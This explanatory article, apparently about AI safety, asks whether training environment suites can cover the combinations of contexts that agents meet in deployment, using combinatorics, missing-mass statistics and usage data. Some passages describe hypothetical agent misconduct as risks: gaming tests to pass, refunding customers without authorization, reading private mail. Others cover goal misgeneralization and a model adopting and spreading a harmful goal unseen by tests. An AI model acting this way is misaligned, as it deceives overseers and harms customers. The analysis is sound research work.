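# Can training environments cover the combinations of contexts that AI agents meet in deployment?

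## What are training environments and deployment contexts?

An AI agent is a language model plus software that connects it to tools, so it can act on a computer as well as write text. Companies use agents to fix programs, fill in spreadsheets, search the web and answer customers' mail. Developers train agents largely by having the model attempt tasks in simulated settings called environments. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can build only a limited number of environments, and customers then use the agent with their own files, tools and instructions, in combinations the developer has never seen. It is an open question in AI safety whether training in the environments determines how the agent will behave in those combinations.

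### From language model to agent

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming along the way. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to do so by training it to imitate example transcripts written by people or a stronger model. Preference tuning usually follows, in which people or another model compare answers and training favours the better ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a further method for subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This method, reinforcement learning with a verifier, uses a program to check each attempt and return a reward without any human label.

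The model still produces only text. It acts through a harness, also called a scaffold, which is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, runs any tool command it finds there, feeds the result back, and repeats until the work is finished. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Changing the harness therefore changes the model's inputs and what it can do, without any retraining.

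Developers can train agents on example transcripts alone, as many early developers did. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, argue that collections of these transcripts are expensive to produce and cannot make a model more capable than the people who wrote them. Agents that learn through practice don't have this limit, but they need a place to practice. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, explain that real offices and servers are poorly suited to this because mistakes cost money, the data are private, and nobody can reset the world to repeat an attempt. Developers therefore build simulations, although Li, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that those built by hand cover a limited range of scenarios.

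### One training episode

An environment consists of a task, tools, a starting state and a verifier. An environment suite is the finite set of all environments on which a developer trains a model. Usage in the field is looser. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the line between "environment" and "task" is fuzzy, and some researchers count everything outside the agent, including users, as part of the environment.

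One of Barber and Denain's examples is a git repository (a folder of code with its history of changes) at a point where some tests fail. The task is to fix the bug. An episode might go as follows.

The harness starts a container, which is a sealed-off computing space, loads the repository into it, and gives the model the task prompt. The model writes a command that lists the files, and the harness runs the command and returns the listing. The model then opens a file, runs the tests, reads the error, edits a function and runs the tests again. Each command and its result make up a step, and the number of steps taken to finish the work is the horizon. When the model signals that it has finished, the verifier runs the tests. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The harness then deletes the container.

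*ClawLoop* (2026) formally defines a task as a tuple of a prompt *p*, a starting workspace state *s₀*, a set of possible actions *A*, a transition function *F* that turns a state and an action into the next state, and a verifier *V* that maps a workspace state to 0 or 1. The verifier's only input is a workspace state, so two attempts that leave identical files behind earn identical rewards, even if the agent read somebody's private mail during one of them. Designers can add checks for such behavior, but only for the kinds they anticipate.

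The reward then has to change the model. In a common method, which Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out for agents, the model attempts the same task several times and the training procedure grades each attempt against the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes actions in the successful attempts more likely and actions in the failed ones less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an improper shortcut that tends to occur in successful attempts becomes more likely along with the good steps. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model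 learns nothing. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

### What varies in deployment

A context is everything that shapes what an agent should do in one piece of work. Suppose a developer at a firm that sells software subscriptions asks a coding agent to find out why some customers pay twice when they change plans mid-month. The agent has never worked on this codebase. It can read and send email because the complaints arrive by email. It also has a pending request from the finance department to send customers this month's invoices by six o'clock.

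A context can be described by its factors, the ways in which it can differ from other contexts. Each factor takes one of several values, and a combination is one choice of value for every factor.

| Factor | Value in the billing case | Another possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Toolset | code editor, test runner, email | web browser only |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | "ask before changing customer data" | no standing instructions |
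| User request | fix the double charge | add a new payment method |
| Codebase or data | an old, unfamiliar billing system | a small public library |
| Tool responses | tests that fail only now and then | clean, consistent output |
| Horizon | some two hundred steps | five steps |
| Other goals in progress | invoices due at six | none |

*Aligning to What?* (2025), by the Chinese model developer MiniMax, lists the things that can change in an agent task. The first five rows match that list.

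A large suite may well include every element of the billing case, such as billing bugs, email tools and pending requests, but it may not have an environment that combines them. The combination changes what the agent should do. If there is only the finance request, the agent should send the invoices, and if there is only the bug, it should fix the bug. With both, sending the invoices on time could charge people twice, so the agent should hold them and tell finance why.

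According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, environment builders can combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor in one environment and interrupt the model halfway through a task with a request to change a feature. So training suites contain combinations of roughly this kind, and the dispute is about the combinations they leave out.

### The argument and the reply

The case for worry runs in four premises.

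1. Combinations of factor values grow in number faster than any environment suite can, so every suite omits most of them.
2. Agents in deployment often work in combinations that their suite omitted.
3. Training does not fix how an agent behaves in a combination on which it never trained.
4. Some of the behaviour that training leaves open could be the capable pursuit of a harmful goal.

If all four hold, good behaviour throughout the suite does not establish that an agent is safe to deploy.

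The first premise is mostly arithmetic, since seven factors with ten values each already allow ten million combinations. The second is hard to deny in general, but how often it happens has to be measured. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes frontier models as open-ended by design and useful because they can respond to so many users, tools and situations. The developer does not control the harness either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that anyone with access to a model's programming interface can build a scaffold for it, and the company that trained the model will have seen few of the results.

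Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which concerns the rewards. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does next from what it has observed. If two policies act alike in every trained combination and differently elsewhere, they earn the same reward, so the scoring favours neither. This does not mean that an agent acts at random in a new context, and its response may be perfectly orderly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example. A model trained on labels that are always correct may learn to give the correct label, or it may learn to give the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code that the engineer would label incorrectly. For the billing agent, the corresponding pair might be "repair the cause of the fault" and "make the tests pass".

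Which of the two a developer ends up with depends on the model's inductive biases, its leanings towards learning some rules rather than others. These come from its pretraining, its architecture and the order of its training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young divide the hope that these biases will lead to good results into two assumptions, that desirable behaviour in training carries over to new scaffolds and that it carries over to new real-world situations. They think the assumption about scaffolds has had too little attention, but acknowledge that the evidence against it is still preliminary.

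The reply to the argument denies the third premise. On this view, rewards alone may not determine behaviour, but they do when the learner has suitable biases and the environments are varied enough. Learning has to extend to new cases to be useful. An agent that has learned to fix bugs in a thousand codebases, and has learned elsewhere to hold back a message when its contents are in doubt, does not need an environment that combines the two.

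*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what people want from a system as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test situations, measure of loss and threshold for acceptable loss. The system trains on a sample of these requirements, and an evaluator can draw fresh ones to estimate how often it violates requirements it wasn't trained on. One of the paper's theorems shows that 8·log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements are enough to estimate the gap between trained and untrained requirements within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, that comes to 3,506. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population, so it would be enough for ten million possible requirements or ten trillion.

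This is a serious objection to the view that the counting settles the matter by itself, but it has two limits. First, the fresh requirements must come from the same population that the guarantee is about, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend and when learning will generalize across them. Second, the gap is a difference of averages. If each violation is scored between 0 and 1, a total failure confined to one requirement in a thousand moves the average by only 0.001, far less than an error of 0.1.

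A failure that rare matters mainly for catastrophic risk. An agent that handles ten million tasks a month will meet a one-in-a-million context about ten times a month, and a single instance could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the agent forms a harmful plan rather than making a mistake. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how this might happen. A model with largely benign motives adopts a harmful goal in an unusual context, such as when it receives an exceptionally ambitious real-world task. Tests before release miss this tendency because they never include that context. The goal could then spread to other copies of the model through material they share. The post describes this as quite unlikely for the models of its time, which were poor at long-term planning and concealment, but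 predicts that the risk will grow as models improve.

### Competence and conduct

Whether training generalizes is a question about both competence and conduct. Competence is the ability to complete a task, and good conduct means completing it without deception, sabotage or going beyond what someone authorized. The billing agent shows competence if it finds the fault and repairs it. Its conduct is good if it also doesn't weaken the tests, leaves the customers' private correspondence alone and tells finance that the invoices may be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make nearly the same distinction between a model's capabilities (what it would usually succeed at if it tried) and its propensities (what it tends to do).

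In a new context, an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin, even though the reward had been correct throughout. They argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incapacity, because a capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

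This makes the fourth premise odd, because it requires generalization to work at least in part. An agent that failed in every unfamiliar codebase would be a nuisance but seldom a threat. The danger comes from an agent that stays competent in new combinations of contexts but no longer behaves well. Evidence that agents can do unfamiliar tasks therefore answers only part of the argument, and it adds to the worry if their conduct generalizes less well than their competence.

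Training for conduct may lag behind training for capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe that training in tool use and multi-step work typically aims at capability, while the standard methods for shaping a model's conduct compare alternative short replies to short prompts. An agent trained this way and deployed at the billing firm would have had much more practice at repairing code than at deciding whether to send the invoices at six.

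## How fast do combinations of tools, users, codebases and goals grow?

The worry's first premise is that combinations of tools, users, codebases and goals outgrow every environment suite, and multiplication is nearly enough to show this. It is less clear what this implies about agents, because the total includes combinations that can never occur and counts separately many that call for exactly the same action.

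### The arithmetic

Suppose *k* factors describe a context and each takes one of *v* values. Any value of the first factor can go with any value of the second, which gives *v* × *v* pairs, and each pair can go with any value of the third. All *k* factors together therefore have *v*ᵏ combinations.

Six factors with twenty values each give 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. If each environment contains one combination, a suite of 200,000 environments covers at most 0.31 percent of them. A seventh factor with twenty values raises the total to 1.28 billion and cuts the maximum coverage to 0.016 percent. The developer would have to build twenty times as many environments to get back to 0.31 percent, and twenty times as many again if there were an eighth factor with twenty values.

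Four factors with twenty values each have 160,000 combinations, which 200,000 environments could fully cover only if the developer assigned environments to combinations one by one. If the values were chosen at random, environments would often repeat one another, and 200,000 of them would cover about 71 percent of the combinations. Five factors have 3.2 million combinations, too many for 200,000 environments to cover with either method.

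Twenty values is a low figure for some factors. A toolset is a selection from all the tools that exist, and there are *n*! ÷ (*r*! × (*n* − *r*)!) ways to choose *r* tools from *n*, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Choosing ten tools from a thousand gives about 2.6 × 10²³ toolsets. A thousand is a modest assumption. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the number of public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. That 35-fold increase multiplies the number of possible ten-tool sets by about 3 × 10¹⁵.

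Some environment builders rely on this kind of growth. In *CompoWorld*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, that can be combined into a single workplace. There are about 147 billion possible combinations of five services and 686 trillion of seven, and adding a 449th service would create 1.66 billion new combinations of five. Developers can therefore make new training environments from existing parts, but they can't come close to covering every combination. When Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size, their largest training set had 3,000 examples, each with its own selection of services. That is about one example for every 49 million possible combinations of five.

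Goals can also overlap in time. Suppose an agent has two goals of ten steps each. The steps of each goal must stay in order, but the agent may switch between the goals at any point. The sequence is fixed once ten of its twenty positions are assigned to the first goal, so there are 184,756 possible orders. A third ten-step goal raises the number to 30! ÷ (10!)³, or about 5.6 × 10¹².

The agent's own history also adds combinations, because what it should do at step 150 depends on what happened before. If *b* different things can happen at each step, a job of *H* steps has *b*ᴴ possible histories. With *b* = 2 (a test passes or fails, for example), a five-step job has 32 and the two-hundred-step billing job has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

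A single environment produces more than one history because the model attempts the task repeatedly and its attempts diverge, but this helps only with short tasks. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to work in a computer terminal, using 500 updates with 8 tasks per update and 32 attempts per task, or 128,000 attempts in total. Even if every attempt had been at the same task, with two possible outcomes per step, they could have covered all possible histories for at most 16 steps. Attempts in this suite typically took 25 to 30.

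### How large are present suites?

Published environment counts are hard to compare because developers use the word "environment" in two ways. Under the definition used so far, each environment has one task, so two tasks in the same codebase count as two environments. Many developers instead use the word for a reusable set of tools, data and rules, in which they pose many tasks. The two counts can differ greatly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained in 147 environments with 2,201,439 tasks, or about 15,000 tasks per environment. *EnvSched* (2026) reports 85 environments and 953 tasks for the EnvFactory suite, and 191 environments and about 7,000 task scenarios for the EnvScaler suite.

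Researchers measure the largest suites of real programming work by the number of tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 33.3 million pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on the code-hosting site GitHub and filtered them down to about a million good candidates. For each candidate, an agent tried to build a container and a test script that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This produced 807,693 environments, fewer than the "millions" in the paper's title. They come from 52,960 codebases, an average of about fifteen from each.

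Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 announcement from an AI infrastructure company, uses "365,000+ environments" in its title but about 365,000 "tasks" in its text. The company put 23 existing collections behind one interface, with about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks and 137,600 search tasks. The search tasks consist only of questions and scoring rules, so the harness has to supply the search tool. The total also includes tasks that don't work properly. One collection contributes 32,079 tasks to the total, of which 6,275 passed Prime Intellect's own filtering and checks. Adding this total to those of other suites could count some tasks twice, because it includes an earlier version of the TMAX tasks.

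Other developers have built suites for science and office tools. *POSEIDON* (2026) presents PEARL, a collection of 97,659 scientific environments from 7,110 code repositories. Its method creates many tasks from one repository by altering individual steps of a scientific workflow. From the same 306 repositories, it produced 5,370 environments, compared with 575 for an earlier method. *Agent-World* (2026) has 1,978 environments, each a database with its own tools. MiniMax gives only round figures for its M2.5 model, with hundreds of thousands of environments overall and more than 200,000 for coding.

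The last column of the table shows the largest share of the 64 million combinations that each suite could cover, assuming each task uses a different combination.

| Suite | Published size | Unit of the count | Largest possible share of 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avalon-M1* | 2,201,439 | task, in 147 settings | 3.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 807,693 | past code change | 1.3% |
| Prime Intellect | about 365,000 | task, in 23 collections | 0.57% |
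| MiniMax, coding only | more than 200,000 | coding environment | about 0.31% |
| *POSEIDON* | 97,659 | research task | 0.15% |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | terminal task | 0.02% |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | database with tools | depends on the tasks |

Suites usually cover fewer combinations than these ceilings allow, because their tasks resemble one another in most respects. Every SWE-Universe task requires a change to an existing codebase, and a test script scores the result. If a suite keeps three of the six factors constant, it can cover at most 20³, or 8,000, of the 64 million combinations, however many tasks it contains. Developers can vary some factors without building anything new, though. For example, Chen and colleagues ran a model through their environments in five different harnesses.

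A stricter way of counting gives even lower totals for these suites. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an environment as new only if the tools, the form of the data, the way actions change it or the verifier's interface differs. It separately counts "worlds", such as distinct codebases, apps or websites. A new bug in a familiar codebase counts as neither a new environment nor a new world, and the paper found that adding such content did little to improve its agents. By this measure, SWE-Universe has 52,960 worlds.

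Ivison and colleagues generated each of the 13,565 tasks in TMAX by choosing values on nine axes, including subject area, programming language, type of user, task complexity and kind of verifier. Multiplying the smallest number of options they list for each axis gives about 827 million possible task descriptions, and multiplying the largest gives about 2.5 trillion. The tasks therefore cover at most one in 61,000 of the possible descriptions, all of which are for terminal work.

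### Impossible, equivalent and irrelevant combinations

Many combinations need no training because they cannot arise. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes a builder for desktop environments that pairs an application only with files it can open, so it never puts a sound recording in a spreadsheet program. Ivison and colleagues tie each type of user to one subject area. They have nine areas with at least six user types in each, or at least 54 types in total. Pairing every type with every area would give at least 486 combinations, and their rule keeps only one in nine. The order of actions is often constrained too. In an example from *Agent-World*, an agent booking a flight has to check availability, then book, then update the calendar, so only one of the six possible orders is valid.

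Excluding impossible combinations helps less if it removes a fixed share of the total than if it slows the total's growth. If 99 percent of the 64 million combinations were impossible, the remaining 640,000 would be fewer than the tasks in SWE-Universe, and enumerating them might look feasible. But adding a seventh factor, with 99 percent of combinations still impossible, would raise the number to 12.8 million.

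Treating equivalent combinations as one can remove far more of them. In Yang and colleagues' formal model, an action in one service leaves the state of every other service unchanged. If two ten-step goals use separate services and neither needs information from the other, all 184,756 ways to interleave their steps end in the same state, and the agent has nothing to learn about ordering. The billing case is different because the goals affect each other. Suppose the repair ends with installing the fix and the finance request ends with sending the invoices. The order of these two steps is all that matters to the customers. The agent installs the fix first in exactly half of the 184,756 orders, and in the other half it sends invoices that may be wrong.

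*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for whether two environments are the same from an agent's point of view. Each policy in a chosen class acts in both environments over a horizon *H*, and the test compares the probabilities of the resulting sequences of observations, actions and feedback. The distance between the environments is the largest difference that any policy in the class can produce. If the distance is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart, even if their internal code differs.

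Whether two environments count as different depends on which policies are in the class. Two billing systems could be identical to every agent that only reads and edits code, yet differ as soon as an agent issues a refund. A developer who probes only with well-behaved policies may therefore count two environments as one even though they differ where misconduct becomes possible. The test can also overcount what an agent has to learn, because different customer names are enough to make two environments distinguishable but rarely change what the agent should do.

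Such irrelevant differences account for a large part of the raw count. The billing repair needs a code editor, a test runner and email. If the agent has ten tools from a catalogue of a thousand, about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ toolsets contain those three, and they may all be equivalent for repairing the fault. Every other factor can shrink in the same way. If the twenty values of each factor fall into three groups, and values in the same group always call for the same action, the 64 million combinations reduce to 3⁶, or 729. The number still grows exponentially, and a seventh factor would raise it to 2,187, but a suite of 200,000 could cover all of these many times over. The raw count is therefore an upper bound on what an agent has to learn, and the true figure may be many orders of magnitude smaller.

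However, the developer has to work out how to group contexts, and the right groups for competence may not be the right ones for conduct. Suppose one of the seven spare tools can issue refunds. It doesn't affect how to repair the fault, but it lets the agent quiet the complaints by refunding customers without permission. Similarly, an operator's instruction to ask before changing customer data doesn't affect which repair works, but it determines whether the agent may carry out that repair without asking. A developer who merges contexts because the same solution passes the tests could leave out the differences that good conduct depends on.

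### The missing premise

A realistic set of factors produces too many combinations for any developer to train an agent on all of them, even after generous pruning. But the agent won't necessarily fail on the combinations left out.

Most new employees cope with office work even though they have met a negligible fraction of the possible combinations of software, colleagues, files and deadlines. Addition is a clearer example, because a child can learn to add any of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits from a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. By contrast, a thief who learns that 4-1-7 doesn't open a combination lock learns nothing about 4-1-8, and has to try the combinations one by one. Addition and the lock can have equally many combinations, but the answer for one combination can be worked out from others only in addition.

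So besides its premise about numbers, the argument must also assume that in a significant number of omitted combinations, what the model learned from the trained ones does not lead it to the right action. Whether this is true depends partly on the tasks. If each factor affected the right action separately, an agent would need to learn about only 120 values (six factors times twenty), and a modest suite can include all of them. Even covering every pair of values takes relatively few environments. The difficulty arises when the right action depends on several factors jointly, as when a billing fault makes a routine request for invoices a mistake.

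Rules that earn the same reward throughout the training suite can still lead to different behavior outside it, so how a model behaves there depends on which rule it learned. The number of omitted combinations, whether a thousand or 10²³, doesn't affect which one it learned.

Some evidence suggests that agents can become more competent without training on most combinations. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a minute fraction of the possible sets of services, and its scores rose on all eight of their benchmarks, though it still completed only about a third of the tasks on one test of business workflows. Counting combinations also treats them all as equally important, although some come up daily and others never will, so the count doesn't measure how much of an agent's actual work falls outside its training suite.

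The number of combinations is a problem for testing as well as training, and it is harder to avoid in testing. Even if a developer is right that an agent generalizes well, they may still be unable to check every combination. A random sample of 3,506 combinations, the size that follows from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, would give a good estimate of the average failure rate. But if the agent misbehaved in just one of the 64 million combinations, a random test of that size would have about one chance in 18,000 of finding it.

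## How much real use do heavy-tailed contexts leave outside a training suite?

A suite that covers one combination in a million could still cover most of an agent's work if customers keep asking for the same few things. If they ask for many different things, each only rarely, the same suite could miss a large part of the work. The missing mass measures this risk. It is the probability that the next context drawn has never come up before, and it is large when the distribution of contexts has a heavy tail, meaning that many individually rare contexts together make up a large share of the total.

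### Estimating the missing mass

If context *j* comes up with probability *pⱼ*, the missing mass after *n* draws is the sum of *pⱼ* over all the contexts that have not yet appeared. Nobody can add these up directly, because the probabilities of unseen contexts are unknown. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Their solution, the Good-Turing estimate, takes one division:

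estimated missing mass = number of contexts that came up exactly once ÷ number of draws

Suppose a company logs 20 agent sessions. Nine fix bugs in a web shop, five update a sales spreadsheet and three answer refund requests. The other three are one-offs: a tax form, a server migration and a contract translation. The estimate is 3 ÷ 20, or about a 15 percent chance that the next session will have a context that isn't in the log.

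This works because a session's context is missing from the other 19 sessions only if it came up exactly once, which is true of three sessions out of 20. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, give the exact relation: the expected missing mass after *n* draws, multiplied by *n* + 1, equals the expected number of contexts that come up exactly once in *n* + 1 draws.

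The estimate depends on which contexts count as the same. It is 100 percent if the company distinguishes sessions by the exact contents of their files, because all 20 are then one-offs, and zero if it distinguishes only coding from office work. To get a useful estimate, the company has to group contexts that call for the same action. As with the raw counts, a grouping that works for assessing competence may not work for assessing conduct.

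### Heavy and light tails

Many natural frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the *k*-th most common context has a probability proportional to *k*⁻ᵃ for some exponent *a* above 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail.

After *n* draws, a sample probably includes the contexts whose probability is well above 1/*n* and lacks most of those well below it. Under the power law, probability falls to 1/*n* at a rank proportional to *n*^(1/*a*). The contexts beyond any rank *K* have a total probability roughly proportional to *K*^−(*a*−1). Setting *K* to this rank shows that the missing mass shrinks roughly as *n*^−(1−1/*a*). *Domains of Attraction on Countable Alphabets* (2015) shows that if *p*ₖ = *c*·*k*⁻ᵃ, the expected missing mass multiplied by *n*^(1−1/*a*) approaches the constant *c*^(1/*a*)·Γ(1 − 1/*a*)/*a*, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

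The table shows this formula's results for two exponents alongside a light-tailed case, in which each context is half as common as the one before it.

| Sessions drawn | Missing mass, *a* = 1.25 | Missing mass, *a* = 2 | Missing mass, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 2.2% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.69% | 0.014% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 0.22% | 0.0014% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 0.069% | 0.00014% |

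With ten times as many samples, 63 percent of the missing mass remains at *a* = 1.25, the heaviest of these tails, 32 percent at *a* = 2, and 10 percent in the light-tailed case. Halving the missing mass takes 32 times as many samples at *a* = 1.25, four times as many at *a* = 2, and twice as many with the light tail. At *a* = 1.25, a developer could increase its sample a thousandfold and still find that one session in fifteen involved a context it had not sampled.

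A small set of possible contexts also keeps the missing mass low. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) proves that with *N* possible contexts and *t* draws, the expected missing mass is at most *N*/(*e*·*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. If the 64 million combinations of six factors reduce to 729 groups that call for different actions, 200,000 draws leave at most an expected 0.13 percent of use uncovered, however unevenly the groups occur. Without that reduction, the bound is above 100 percent, and so uninformative, for anything under 23 million draws.

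The Good-Turing estimate is reliable for heavy tails, where the missing mass is a serious problem. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that for these tails the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can achieve the same relative accuracy for every distribution. The estimate fails for light tails, such as the geometric one in the table, but their missing mass soon becomes tiny.

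A company could estimate its own exponent. According to Ben-Hamou and colleagues, the number of contexts that came up once, divided by the number of distinct contexts, estimates 1/*a*. If a log of 200,000 sessions had 23,600 distinct contexts, of which 18,900 came up once, the missing mass would be about 9 percent and *a* would be about 1.25. Another of their formulas predicts that a second 200,000 sessions would add about 17,500 new contexts.

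All of this assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real sessions come in clusters, since a single firm may run the same odd job every night. A larger problem with applying the estimate to a training suite is that developers assemble suites from public code, generated tasks and older collections rather than sampling them from deployment. The one-offs in a suite therefore indicate how likely the developer's next environment is to be new, which may have little to do with what customers will ask for next. A suite of 200,000 environments can cover far less use than 200,000 logged sessions if most of the environments are similar coding tasks, or more if the developer chose them well. To measure a suite's coverage, a developer would have to take a random sample of real sessions and count how many have contexts that appear in the suite.

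### New values and new combinations

A context can fall outside a suite because it contains a value the suite lacks, such as a tool the agent has never used, or because it combines familiar values in a new way.

The share of contexts with at least one untrained value grows quickly with the number of factors. If ten independent factors describe a context and each takes a trained value 95 percent of the time, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of contexts have trained values on every factor. The other 40 percent contain something the agent never trained on, even though the suite looks nearly complete on each factor. If each factor takes a trained value 99 percent of the time, the share of contexts with only trained values rises to about 90 percent.

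The factors are unlikely to be independent, however. A firm with an unusual codebase may well have unusual tools and instructions too. The share of contexts free of untrained values could be anywhere from 50 percent, if those values never coincided, to 95 percent, if they always occurred together. We can't determine the actual share from statistics on each factor separately.

A context may combine features in a new way even if each feature appeared in training. If three features each occur independently in one session in a thousand, a suite of 200,000 environments with the same frequencies would have about 200 examples of each, but all three would occur together only once in a billion sessions. A company that ran a billion sessions would see one such case on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one. One such combination hardly affects average performance, but ten million different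 ones, each with a probability of one in a billion, would make up 1 percent of all use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets used before release typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Most of those queries are not long agent sessions, but at that volume a one-in-a-billion query can be expected every day.

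Developers may still be able to predict some rare failures. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when every answer so far has been harmless. They fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

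The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the extremes continue a trend visible in the smaller sample. It suits failures that gradually become more likely as queries become more provocative. But if an agent misbehaves only when three particular features coincide, and no test query contains all three, the highest scores may not reflect this failure.

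### What companies have published about agent use

The published data consistently show that agent use has a large common core, mostly software work. Estimates of its size differ, partly because the sources count different things. AISI compiled the following shares for computing and mathematics occupations.

| Source of the data | What was counted | Share in computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
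| Public tool servers | downloads | 92% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models | tokens | 58% |
| Anthropic's programming interface | usage | 52% |
| Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity | queries | 30% |

Tool downloads are similarly concentrated. AISI verified 19,388 public tool servers and found that servers from registered companies held under 5 percent of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Many of the less-downloaded tools have narrow purposes. When AISI matched tools to the 18,796 work tasks in a US government catalogue, 2,060 tasks had at least one tool and only 766 had ten or more, although AISI warns that matching at this level of detail is less reliable. Downloads measure installation rather than use, so a popular tool may go unused.

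In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering makes up nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other fields make up much of the rest, each with no more than a few percent. The sample counts each call separately, so jobs with many steps weigh more than short ones. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These calls matter disproportionately for conduct, because nobody can undo them if the agent exceeded its authority.

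Session lengths have a long tail as well. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so by January one stretch of work in a thousand lasted at least 60 times as long as the median. In a survey that AISI cites, 68 percent of organisations deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

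A later study of the same product, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. It sorts them into nine kinds of work. Fixing code accounts for 26 percent of sessions, writing code for 25 percent and operating software for 17 percent. The rest involve testing, planning, exploring, data analysis and prose. A typical session has about four exchanges, and each prompt leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. By this measure, the two-hundred-step billing job is unusually long but not extreme.

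When use is sorted into nine categories, the tail is negligible, and any serious suite could cover all nine. But "fixing code" includes both correcting a typo in a hobby project and the billing repair with invoices due at six. The agent has to notice the difference between these two cases, which the categories don't capture.

Nobody has published how often particular tools, instructions, codebases, session lengths and competing goals occur together. Some of the reasons are technical. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into sessions, so it can't reconstruct what their agents did from start to finish. Its privacy rules also exclude any cluster of activity with too few calls or customers, which removes the rarest uses from the published results. Anthropic's later study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, and AISI acknowledges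 that counting tools misses the context in which agents use them.

The exponent *a* for agent contexts is therefore unknown, and 1.25 and 2 are only illustrations. A company with full logs could estimate it, but the estimate would soon be out of date. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to 20 percent. A suite that matched use in October would have had too much debugging and too little writing and data analysis by April.

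### Rare cases in classification and driving

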